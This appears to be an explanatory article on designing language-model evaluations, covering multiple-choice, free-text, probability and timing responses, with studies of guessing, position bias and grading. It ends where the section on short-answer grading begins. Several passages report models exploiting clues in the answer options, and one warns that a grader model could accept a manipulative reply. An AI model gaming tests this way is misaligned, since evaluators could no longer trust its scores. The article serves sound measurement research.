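# Which responses an evaluation should capture: multiple-choice selection, free text, token probabilities and response time as evidence

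## How a response becomes evidence of a capability

An evaluation is a test of what a person or computer system can do. School examinations are evaluations, and so are the benchmarks that developers use to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An evaluation records a *response*, such as a ticked letter, a paragraph, a probability or a time in seconds. From the response, the examiner infers a *capability*, the ability that the test is meant to measure, because no evaluation observes an ability directly. Test theorists call such an ability a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts it with a person's height, which anyone can measure directly.

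Someone has to decide which response to record, and the decision affects everything that follows. Take one question:

> Which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Mars? A nitrogen, B carbon dioxide, C argon, D oxygen.

The right answer is B. Suppose an examiner gives one language model this question several times and records something different each time. The replies and figures below are invented.

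| What the examiner records | What the model returns | What a simple marking rule makes of it |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen letter | B | Right |
| A short answer, with no options shown | CO2 | Wrong if the rule demands the words "carbon dioxide", right if it accepts synonyms |
| A long-form answer | "The air on Mars is thin and mostly carbon dioxide, with oxygen as the second gas." | Right about the main gas, wrong about the second, which is nitrogen |
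| The probability of each letter | A 0.38, B 0.47, C 0.05, D 0.10 | Right, by a narrow margin |
| The time taken | 0.9 seconds | No mark at all without some further rule |

All five rows describe the same model. An examiner who kept only the first row would conclude that the model knows the answer, and would miss that it came close to choosing nitrogen, which the fourth row shows.

Published evaluations capture different kinds of response. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 46.4% used free responses at least in part, 40.0% multiple choice, and 38.5% short answers of a few words. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, describes three ways to mark a multiple-choice question: let the model write a letter, compare the probabilities of the letters, or compare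 the probabilities of the full answers. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (2024) compares five methods and finds that the predictions depend on which one is used.

### Evidence-centered design

Educational testing had a theory of how to infer a capability from a response long before chatbots. *On the structure of educational assessments* (Mislevy, Steinberg and Almond, 2003) sets out evidence-centered design, which treats a test as an argument from what the examiner observed to what the examiner wants to claim.

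Mislevy and Riconscente (2005), in *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design*, compare the argument to one in a court. A witness saw the defendant driving a red car shortly after a red car was stolen. The sighting supports the claim that she stole it, but a friend might have lent her a different red car that day. The sighting is connected to the claim by a *warrant*, a generalisation about what usually happens, which can have exceptions. On the Mars question, the evidence is the test-taker's choice of B, and the claim is that they know the main gas. The warrant is that people who know it pick B, while most of the others pick something else. Some who don't know it will also pick B, since a blind guess has a one in four chance of landing on it.

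A response becomes evidence only in relation to a particular claim about the person who gave it. In *Psychometric Principles in Student Assessment*, Mislevy, Wilson and colleagues (2002) therefore put the question "evidence about what?" first. In their example, pupils in a science course play a public health official and advise a town on whether to chlorinate its water. Scorers give each written answer two marks from 0 to 4, one for using evidence and one for weighing the advantages against the drawbacks. The sample answer in the report contains "edjucated" and "articals", but neither scale covers spelling. A teacher of English could mark the same answer as evidence of a different capability.

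The difference is the *evidence rule*, the stated procedure that turns a response into a score. A response type without an evidence rule supports no conclusion, so the 0.9 seconds in the table received no score.

Evidence-centered design divides test construction into several specifications, called models. The student model specifies what the test measures. The task model describes the situation in which the test-taker responds, and Mislevy and Riconscente include the form of the response there, such as a multiple-choice item, an essay or an illustration. The evidence model contains the scoring procedure and the statistics that connect scores to the capability. The assembly model sets out how many tasks the test needs, since a single piece of evidence is rarely enough to support a claim about what someone knows.

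### ECBD: the same argument for benchmarks

*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts the framework to benchmarks for language technology as Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design. The designer first states who will use the results and for what, then works through five modules.

1. The capability module defines what the benchmark measures, for instance knowledge of the planets.
2. The content module is the pool of available questions, the Mris question among them.
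3. The adaptation module fixes how each test-taker receives a question: the instructions, any worked examples, the layout of the options.
4. The assembly module selects the questions that the benchmark will actually use.
5. The evidence module turns the responses into a result.

The choice of which responses to capture belongs to the fifth module, which has two parts. *Extraction* specifies what to record from each response and what to infer from that record. For example, it might score the letter B as 1 and any other reply as 0. *Accumulation* combines the scores from many questions into a measurement, usually by averaging them.

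Extraction and accumulation can fail independently. If the extraction rule marks "CO2" as an error, averaging over a thousand questions will still carry the mistake into the final score. Accumulation can fail even when the marks are correct. Mislevy and Riconscente regard a plain sum as sufficient when the items give fairly independent evidence about the same proficiency, and ten questions that all depend on knowing the composition of Martian air would not meet that condition.

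Liu and colleagues require the designer to describe, justify and support the choice made in each module. For the response to the Mars question, the description might be that the examiner records the letter the model writes and gives 1 for B and 0 for everything else, including a reply with no letter. The justification might be that picking B takes knowledge, because the distractors (the wrong options) are all real atmospheric gases that a person with a hazy memory would find plausible.

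That justification is only a hypothesis, and supporting it takes theoretical or experimental evidence. For example, one could ask many models the question without the options and check whether those that had picked B also answer "carbon dioxide". This check uses an old principle from test theory, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* restates for language models: two measures of the same capability should correlate, and should do so more strongly than measures of different capabilities.

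Designers often omit this last step. Liu and colleagues found little such evidence for the three benchmarks they examined. In Bean and colleagues' larger sample, only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. Following earlier benchmarks doesn't establish that the same approach suits the capability now being tested.

### Validity and the two main threats to it

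The designer is trying to establish validity. The usual definition comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, joint guidance from three American associations for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME). The 2014 edition defines validity as the "degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a given use. Validity is therefore a property of an interpretation, and a test can support one interpretation of its scores but not another.

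Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, shows how much an interpretation can add to a number. "The model answered 430 of 500 questions" describes only those 500 questions, while "The model reasons well" is also a claim about differently worded questions, other formats and real use. A larger question pool makes the first statement more precise but does not strengthen the inference from it to the second.

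That step fails in two main ways. In the first, the score reflects something other than the capability, which test theory calls *construct-irrelevant variance*. Stanford AIMS Lab writes the response of model $i$ to question $j$ as

$$Y_{ij} = \lambda_j\,\theta_i + \gamma_j\,N_i + z_{ij}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the capability, $N_i$ is a nuisance such as a liking for one option letter, and $z_{ij}$ is whatever is peculiar to that question. The weights $\lambda_j$ and $\gamma_j$ give the strength with which capability and nuisance affect the response. Because the nuisance acts on many questions at once, it does not average out as random error does.

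Many language models favour certain option positions. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model knows half the answers on a test and writes B whenever it does not know. If B is the right letter for 40% of the questions it does not know, it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. It would have scored 0.625 if the right answers had been spread evenly over the four letters. Adding ten thousand questions with the same uneven key would make the estimate more precise but leave it at 0.70. Because the answer to the Mars question is B, this model gets it right whether or not it has any information about Mars.

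The response format can also lower a score, since a model that correctly answers "Mars" may still lose the mark because of a misplaced bracket. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required structured output such as JSON, a strict notation for data, and warned that models can have difficulty producing it.

The second failure is *construct underrepresentation*, which means the score covers only part of the capability. The letter B shows at most that the test-taker can recognise the main gas in a list of four. It doesn't show whether they could name the gas unprompted or know what else is in the air, and the invented model in the table got the second gas wrong. Once the examiner has dealt with guessing, the letter may be enough to support the claim "knows which gas is the most common on Mars", but it covers only a small part of "understands the atmosphere of Mars".

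A response type that reduces one of the two threats tends to increase the other. A long-form answer covers more of what "understands" means than a letter does, but its score, unlike a letter's, can also depend on fluency and length, which have nothing to do with Mars.

### How a language model produces a response

An examiner can partly inspect how a language model gets from question to answer, which is not possible with a person. Several response types depend on this access.

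The model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, with the probabilities adding up to 1. A separate rule, the *decoding method*, then picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. A setting such as temperature may sharpen or flatten the probabilities before the draw. The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the decoding method picks an end-of-reply marker or the reply reaches a length limit.

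The probability of a whole string follows from these steps. If $x$ is the question and $y$ an answer made of tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given the question and the tokens before it. Suppose that after the Mars question, shown without options, the model gives "carbon" a probability of 0.60 and then gives "dioxide" a probability of 0.95 after "carbon". The string "carbon dioxide" then has probability 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. Long strings have tiny probabilities, so researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In this invented example, the sum is −0.51 + (−0.05) = −0.56. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024), a test of basic world knowledge, scores its sentences with this kind of sum.

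The 0.57 is the probability of one wording. If the model also gives "CO2" a probability of 0.05, that is counted separately, although a chemist would consider both wordings the same answer.

An examiner can therefore record either the text a model happened to generate or the probabilities used to pick each token. The two also require different amounts of computation. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) explains that a model can score a fixed string in a single pass but needs one pass per token to write a reply.

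Many current models write *reasoning tokens* before they state an answer. The mechanism is the same, but the answer now depends on the reasoning as well as on the question. The letter B might have a probability of 0.47 straight after the question and 0.99 after a passage that correctly recalls the thin carbon dioxide air of Mars. In another run the model might write a passage that confuses Mars with Earth, and B would sink. Writing $r$ for a passage of reasoning and $a$ for an answer, the model's overall chance of giving that answer is

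$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

an average over every passage it could have written, weighted by how probable each passage is. Nobody can list them all. In practice an evaluator runs the model repeatedly and counts the answers.

### Which responses people and models share

People and models can both choose a letter, give a rating, write a short answer or write an essay. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* tested both on the same material in two of these ways, with a plausibility rating from 1 to 5 and a choice between two contexts for a sentence. Its third measure, log-probability, came only from the models. People have no readable list of probabilities for their next word. They can say how sure they are, but that is a further response, which models can also give.

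Token probabilities are not available for every model. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of mathematics questions with three options each, used them to score models whose weights anyone can download. The closed models did not provide their probabilities, so the researchers had those models write an answer instead. A gap between the two groups' scores could come from mathematical ability or from the different response types, and readers cannot tell which from the scores alone.

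Response time is mostly not comparable between people and models. The worksheet that accompanies Liu and colleagues' framework lists response time for people and running time for models. A person's response time includes reading, remembering and hesitating. A model's running time depends heavily on the hardware and on how many other users the server has at that moment, so the 0.9 seconds in the table might be 0.3 on a faster machine with no change in the answer. The number of reasoning tokens is closer to a measure of effort, but it has no direct human equivalent.

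Even when people and models give the same type of response, it may not support the same inferences about them. Fauss (2025), in *How Do We Evaluate Large Language Models?*, points out that a test of critical thinking for people allows for differences in literacy but assumes that everyone can count. Language models are highly literate but may lack basic skills such as counting. A schoolchild who writes "carbon dioxide" has probably learned the fact in a lesson on the planets, so the answer is also weak evidence that the child knows other things about Venus. How well a model's right answer to one question predicts right answers to related questions has to be tested by experiment.

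## Selection from given options: guessing, shortcuts and how to limit them

A multiple-choice question has a *stem* (the question itself), a *key* (the right option) and *distractors* (the wrong options). The examiner writes these parts, shuffles the options, records the letter the test-taker picks and corrects the total for lucky guesses, and each of these steps can distort the score.

### From the stem to a corrected score

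A good stem makes sense without its options. "Which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Mars?" can be asked on its own, but "Which of these gases occurs on Mars?" needs a list. The second question would also have four right answers if the options were nitrogen, carbon dioxide, argon and oxygen. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, recommend stems that do not refer to the options. An examiner can then ask the same question with and without options and compare the results.

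Distractors have to be wrong, plausible and of the same kind as the key. Otherwise, a test-taker may be able to pick the key without seeing the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gives an example from a school science question about what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine, which is the key, on the grounds that everything else belongs in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model switched to the glass bottle.

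It also matters who writes the options. In HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday situations to complete, people wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber report in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) that models shown only the options score higher on HellaSwag than on any other known benchmark. They advise producing all the options of a question in the same way.

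A program should shuffle the options, because writers do not spread correct answers evenly across positions. In a bank of 11,990 questions for Ukrainian judges analysed in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026), the correct answer is A in 28.9% of cases and D in 21.5%. Language models also place correct answers unevenly when they write questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found too few correct answers at D for nearly every model and task.

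The correction for chance rests on a simple picture of guessing. Suppose a test has $N$ questions with $k$ options each, and the test-taker knows $K$ of the answers and guesses blindly at the others. On average, $(N-K)/k$ of the guesses succeed and $k-1$ times as many fail. The number of wrong answers $W$ therefore reveals the number of lucky ones, $W/(k-1)$, and subtracting these from the right answers $R$ leaves

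$$K = R - \frac{W}{k-1}$$

With 70 right answers, 30 wrong ones and four options per question, the corrected score is 70 − 30/3 = 60. The test-taker presumably knew 60 answers and guessed at the other 40, getting 10 of them right. For someone who answers every question, the same correction turns a proportion correct $A$ into $(kA-1)/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of options. This puts blind guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1.

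The assumption that test-takers either know the answer or guess blindly does not always hold. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a test of intuition about training neural networks, checked it by asking questions with 2, 3, 5 and 10 options. The accuracies of four models closely followed the predicted curve, although the fit also included the trivial case of one option, where every answer is correct. The assumption may fail on other material. In the Mars question, someone who can rule out argon and oxygen has an even chance between the remaining two options, and earns a third of a mark on average after the correction. Someone convinced that all planets have air like Earth's picks nitrogen every time and does worse than a blind guesser.

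If everyone answers every question, the correction doesn't change the ranking. It matters when tests have different numbers of options, or when test-takers may leave questions blank. Under *negative marking*, the examiner announces the penalty beforehand. With four options and a penalty of a third of a mark per wrong answer, a test-taker with no idea of the answer gains nothing on average by guessing (1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0). Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber note that such schemes are rare in human testing, where they may cause anxiety, but see no such objection for language models.

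### Finding the letter in a written reply

A language model usually answers a multiple-choice question with a written reply, and a program has to find the chosen letter in it. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared such programs with human readers in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*. They gave eight small models 5,700 questions from a corrected version of MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and varied the instructions. Four people then read a sample of 1,000 replies and noted which letter the model meant, or that it gave no valid answer.

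The readers agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.985. The traditional program searches for fixed patterns, such as "The answer is" followed by a letter. Its agreement with the readers was 0.979 when the instructions prescribed the form of the answer and 0.843 when they required step-by-step reasoning.

In the full set of replies, pattern search found no letter in 8.2% of the step-by-step replies, compared with 0.6% of those in the prescribed form. These missed answers hid a benefit of step-by-step reasoning. Scored by pattern search, the models averaged 57.6% with step-by-step reasoning and 57.7% with the prescribed form. Scored by xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers, they averaged 60.3% and 58.0%.

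Using a second model to extract answers introduces other errors. A reply to the Mars question might explain that the air is carbon dioxide but end with "Answer: A", which is a different option. The human readers treated such contradictory replies as invalid. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 of them, and the better version of xFinder flagged only 1.9%. They also wrote ambiguous replies that settled on no option. On one benchmark, the smaller version of xFinder assigned a letter to as many as 96.9% of these. When the larger version assigned a letter, that letter was the correct answer in up to 89.9% of cases, which suggests that the extractor was solving the question itself. Part of a weak model's score may therefore reflect the extractor's ability.

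Some replies contain no letter because the model reached its token limit. In Ovcharov's tests, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 gave no readable answer in 18.0% of replies on one set of questions with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and in 1.5% with a limit of 4,096. An evaluator therefore has to set a generous limit, decide whether unreadable replies count as wrong, and publish their number. It is worse to read the letter before the model has done the reasoning it was told to do. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision--Language Models* (2026) reports that this produced the letter A about 94% of the time, whereas accuracy reached 75.2% once the model could finish and a program read its final choice.

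### Preference for a position

Even when the letter is extracted correctly, a model's choice may depend partly on the option's position. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured this by putting the correct answer at A in every MMLU question, then at B, C and D. A model with no position preference would score the same all four times. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the scores at the best and worst positions for four of the models they tested.

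| Model | English, immediate answer | English, step by step | Largest gap in four other languages, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 20.1 (Spanish) |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 29.5 (Arabic) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 (Japanese) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 (Chinese) |

Larger size and reasoning both reduce the effect of option order. DeepSeek-V3.2, the only model with a clear gap when its extended reasoning mode was off, lost most of that gap when the mode was on. Option order now makes little difference for a large reasoning model tested in English, but the last column shows that this may not hold in other languages. Worked examples in the prompt can also bring the problem back. With five examples, the gap for Qwen3-1.7B rose to 56.9 points.

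A model can prefer certain positions and still show only a small gap, because it will pick an answer it knows wherever that answer appears. The preference can only show on questions where the model is unsure. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tamba with four commercial models, in which position effects were detectable only at accuracies between roughly 60% and 95%. Ovcharov's results fit this explanation. He hid the questions, so the models had to choose from the options alone, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the last option 45.0% of the time and the first 7.7%.

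The most thorough remedy is to ask each question $k$ times, rotating the options so that each appears in every position once, and to average the results. A model that always writes B then gets the Mars question right in one rotation out of four, which is the chance rate. With four options, this method requires four times as many model runs. Using a single random order per question requires fewer runs and removes the systematic advantage over a large test, though any one result may still be due to luck.

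Moving the key around can also show that a model isn't choosing by position alone. If it were, its accuracies with the key at A, B, C and D would have to add up to 100%, because they would be the rates at which it picks each letter. With the questions hidden, Sonnet 4.6's accuracies added up to 143%, so it was getting information from the options themselves, which shuffling can't remove.

### Choosing the key without the question

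Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, wanted to measure how much information the options contain, so they trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the key from the options with the question removed. They used a benchmark's separate training set if it had one. Otherwise they trained on half of the test questions and measured accuracy on the other half. The last column below applies the correction for chance to their results.

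| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions, two options) | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| GoldenSwag (a cleaned version of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU with ten options) | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |

Two of these benchmarks were attempts to fix earlier versions. TruthfulQA went from four options to two after critics showed that picking the odd one out worked well. GoldenSwag keeps the HellaSwag questions that models had trouble answering blind, yet the trained model scored higher on it than the 87% it reached on HellaSwag.

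The experiment shows that a model could exploit clues in the options, but not that every high-scoring model does. Qwen3-4B was trained specifically to answer from the options alone, using options from the same source. Without that training, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when shown only the options, which is above chance but far below 41%. A model that sees the question may also not need the clues, because it may know the answer. Chandak and colleagues make this reservation too, and add that their figures are lower bounds on how much the options reveal, because a better classifier might find more.

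A *contrast set*, a pair of questions with the same options but different correct answers, can test whether a model ignores the question. The Mars question could be paired with "Which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Earth?", with the same four gases as options. A model that chooses from the options alone gives the same answer to both questions, so it gets at most one right. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber describe an earlier study that applied this method to commonsense questions and found no model that ranked high because of shortcuts in the options.

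### What a gain from seeing the options means

Raman and colleagues compared the scores of 27 models with and without answer options on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU and collections of mathematics problems. In one condition, the model reasoned and then wrote a free answer. In another, it reasoned with the options in view. In a third, it reasoned about the question alone and saw the options only when it had to choose.

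Some gain from options is inevitable, because a model that does not know can guess. The researchers' measure of exploitation allows for this. With $A_{MC}$ for the accuracy with options in view, $A_{FT}$ for the accuracy in free text and $k$ for the number of options, it is

$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\,\frac{k-1}{k}$$

If a model gets 90% of questions right with four options and 60% without them, then $E$ = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20. A model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed at the rest would score 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70 with options. This model scored 0.90, so 20 right answers per 100 questions came from some use of the options beyond blind guessing.

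In the experiment, all models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Models trained to reason generally had larger values of $E$. When a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, it had picked an option close to the answer it calculated (for example, 42 after calculating 41.7) in only about 23% of cases.

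Grading may also account for some of the gap. The researchers graded free answers by strict rules, and marked a number wrong if it had too many digits and the extra ones were incorrect. If such rules reject correct free answers to 8 questions in 100, $A_{FT}$ falls by 0.08 and $E$ rises by 0.06 without any exploitation. The measure therefore depends on how well the free answers are graded, which the next section discusses.

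Whether the remaining gain counts as "exploitation" depends on how the model achieves it. A model can solve an equation by substituting each of the four candidate values and seeing which fits. That requires algebra, and checking a proposed solution is a useful skill, but it takes less skill than finding one. Someone who uses the score to predict how the model will do without a list of candidates will therefore expect too much.

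Balepur, Desai and Rudinger studied what models write when they see only the answer options and not the question. All 12 models they tested scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a benchmark of school science questions. They then sorted 180 passages of reasoning from three of the models by strategy. Some passages relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked the "messiest" of the numbers. Many others recalled facts, ruled out options that were false whatever the question was, or tried to reconstruct the missing question. On ARC, when a model guessed at the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it chose the correct answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

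Reconstructing a question and then answering it takes knowledge of the subject, so the researchers object to treating every success of this kind as a flaw. They acknowledge that a model's written reasoning, which they use as evidence, may not reflect how it arrived at its choice. The reasoning did pass some standard checks, such as mentioning cues the researchers planted in the options.

The dispute is partly about what the score is meant to show. If it is meant to show that a model can tell a right answer from wrong ones, working through the options is the ability itself, and a useful one, since models also rank search results and judge other models' answers. If it is meant to show that a model can answer questions in chemistry, working through the options inflates the score. Picking the option with the messiest number is evidence of neither ability. Most benchmark readers probably have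 the second claim in mind, since Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber estimate that at most 7.2% of requests in one collection of ChatGPT conversations ask the model to evaluate or compare something.

### Four repairs and how they fared

The most common fix is to write more and harder distractors. MMLU-Pro increased the number of options from four to ten, using a language model to write the additional ones. This lowered the expected score from blind guessing, but Chandak and colleagues found that models' accuracy without seeing the question rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. Raman and colleagues found that, after correcting for chance, reasoning models gained more from seeing the options in MMLU-Pro than other models gained from seeing the easier options in MMLU.

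Ovcharov tried a cleverer version on the Ukrainian questions, replacing the distractors with correct answers to other questions so that every option was genuine law. The share of cases in which Sonnet 4.6 picked the key blind fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the chance rate of 25%. This does not solve the problem, because anyone who rules out the model's choice and guesses among the remaining options would still beat chance.

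"None of the above" is meant to stop test-takers from settling for the most plausible option. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested its effect on 28 models with MMLU questions. It made little difference as a wrong option, and the ranking of the models stayed almost the same. Scores fell by 30 to 50% when it replaced the right answer and so became the correct choice. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, six models lost between 9 and 38 percentage points on 68 medical questions changed in the same way. People also find such questions harder. Tam and colleagues cite a study in which the average exam score dropped from 61.4% to 41.8%.

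The drop may have causes other than the models not knowing the answers. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, checked both the reasoning and the choice on 300 arithmetic problems where the correct option was "Something else". The older model GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80.0% of them but chose the right option on only 16.7%. Such models often recalculated repeatedly to reach one of the listed numbers. GPT-4o chose the right option more often (97.7%) than it reasoned correctly (92.7%), since a wrong result that matches no listed number also leads to "Something else".

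The same can happen with the Mars question. If the options are nitrogen, argon, oxygen and "none of the above", a pupil who believes that Mars has an atmosphere of methane gets the mark. Tam and colleagues replace the correct option with "none of the above" only in questions with one exact answer, because in other questions a near miss can become the best remaining option. Raman and colleagues found a further bias when they hid the question. Reasoning models chose "none of the above" 55.8% of the time, although it was right in 25% of cases, apparently because they inferred that there might be a trick.

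Letting the model reason before it sees the options has worked better. The model first works through the question alone, and then the examiner shows the options and allows only a single letter in reply. A model that answered "mostly carbon dioxide" picks B, while one whose answer was "methane" matches no option and has to guess, which the correction for chance can account for. Raman and colleagues concluded that multiple choice remained a good substitute for free answers as long as the model did all its reasoning before seeing the options.

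The procedure requires a model that can make the final choice without further reasoning. Many reasoning models cannot, and they use the second step to reconsider the options. The Qwen3 models were an exception in the study because the researchers could switch off reasoning for that step. Adding "none of the above" in the second step limits the benefit of reconsidering the options, and it lowered most models' scores by 2 to 15 points, but it also introduces the difficulties just described.

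The fourth repair is to remove every question that a model can answer blind. In the most detailed test of this repair, Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options of all 11,990 questions, each in eight random orders, and dropped a question if the model picked the correct option at least five times. Haiku scored 20.4% blind on the remaining 8,128 questions. This is below chance because the filter had kept the questions on which the option Haiku tended to pick was wrong.

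The filter worked much less well against a stronger model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, chose the correct answer to 51.5% of the remaining questions without seeing the questions themselves. Because a model can score above chance just by favouring certain letters, Ovcharov calculated what each model would have scored from its letter preferences alone and subtracted that. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 29.2% blind, which looks better than chance, but only because it answered A to 92% of the questions. After the subtraction, GPT-5.6 still had an excess of 26.5 percentage points and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 24.0. Two other models had excesses of 10.5 and 8.1 points, and the remaining 14 had at most 3.1.

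The commission that runs the judges' exam had published the questions and keys in 2024, so the strong models might have memorized them. Ovcharov tested this by hiding one distractor and asking the models for its exact wording, which nobody could derive from the law. The models sometimes reproduced it, but they were no better at picking the key blind on the questions where they did so than on the others.

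More probably they recognised genuine law. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the correct answer is "perform minor everyday transactions". A distractor changes "minor" to "various", which doesn't match the Civil Code. Someone who knows the code can reject that option without seeing the question. Doing so takes legal knowledge, though not the knowledge the question asks for, and a filter strict enough to remove every such item might also remove much of what separates good models from weak ones. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and publishing each model's blind score next to its normal one. He used only one question bank and one filtering model, so other filters may work better.

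The same study found one design in which the options alone did not help models find the answer. In LEXam, a benchmark made from Swiss law exams, the four-option questions list numbered statements in the stem and offer choices such as "i and iii". Without the stem, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8%. A Mars question in this style would list "i. The air is mostly carbon dioxide", "ii. There is more oxygen than nitrogen" and "iii. Argon is present", with "i and iii" as the correct answer. Such a question still tests only whether someone can judge statements.

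### Why examiners keep the format

Multiple choice has lasted since Frederick Kelly's 1914 reading test because a machine can mark it and two markers with the same key always reach the same score. Open-ended formats need human or model judges, and Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber describe these judges' verdicts as hard to reproduce and easy to game. They would reform multiple choice and keep it for testing comprehension and checking objective facts.

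The other advantage of multiple choice is speed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pupil who knows 60% of a subject can answer either 60 four-option questions or 20 written questions in an hour. The standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about 8 percentage points for the multiple-choice estimate, after correcting for guessing, and about 11 for the written one. Guessing adds noise, but the extra questions reduce the error by more than guessing increases it, and they also let the test cover more topics.

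With language models, multiple choice saves mostly on marking. Chandak and colleagues added up the cost of running 17 models on two benchmarks and found multiple choice no cheaper than free answers graded by a second model. The models wrote longer replies when given options. They tended to solve the question first and, if their answer was not listed, start again or check the options one by one. The researchers still suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside free-answer scores, because a grading model might mark a vague or manipulative reply as correct, and a high score on only the model-graded test would then look suspicious.

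## Short free answers: grading them and comparing them with multiple choice

A short-answer question gives test-takers no options to guess from or search for clues. But it is harder to write, because it must have one right answer even without options, and harder to grade, because someone must decide whether a reply in the test-taker's own words matches that answer.

### Questions that survive without their options

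Medical teachers use a *cover test*, in which they hide the options and see whether an expert can still answer. In *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, Van Wijk, Janse and colleagues (2023) chose questions for one of their exams this way. The question about the main gas on Mars passes, while one that begins "which of the following" usually fails.

Replacing "which of the following" with "what" is often not enough to turn a multiple-choice question into a usable short-answer question. Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions*, made this change to 100 questions from the American licensing examination for doctors. Three physicians then read a sample of the students' replies and rejected 29 of the questions as too ambiguous to mark. A question might ask for the best next step in diagnosis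 and offer five laboratory tests as options. Students then know that the examiner wants a laboratory test, but if the options are removed, they can defend many other steps.

Benchmarks for language models lose even more questions. Chandak and colleagues first had a model rate whether each of the 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro could be answered without the options, which left about 5,500. Two of the researchers examined 800 of these by hand and agreed that 493 were specific enough and had a single right answer. They kept 126 of the 198 graduate-level science questions in another benchmark, GPQA-Diamond. Searching for telltale phrases removes far fewer questions. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) filtered out questions with wording such as "which of the following" or "all of the above", but this removed none of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions.

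Filtering also changes what the test covers. In MMLU-Pro, law, psychology and history lost the most questions, while questions with numerical answers tended to remain. The free-answer version is therefore more of a science test than the original, so a fair comparison of the two formats has to use only the remaining questions in both.

An examiner can make some questions easier to grade by rewriting them. "What is the air on Mars made of?" could draw a full list of gases, the single word "gas" or "mostly CO2". A better version is "Which single gas makes up the largest share of the atmosphere of Mars by volume? Give its name or its chemical formula." This version specifies how many gases to name, how to compare them and how much detail to give. The examiner then lists which answers to accept, in this case "carbon dioxide" and "CO2" but not "carbon" or "a greenhouse gas". A trial with a few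 test-takers can show whether the list omits a correct answer.

Questions with combined options, such as "answers C and D are correct", need a different fix. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) removes the combinations and has the model name every correct statement. It reports that this and other changes, including open-ended rewriting, could be applied to 68% of a collection of more than 38,000 questions. The model still sees the statements, so this format falls between multiple choice and a free answer.

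### Four ways to grade a short answer

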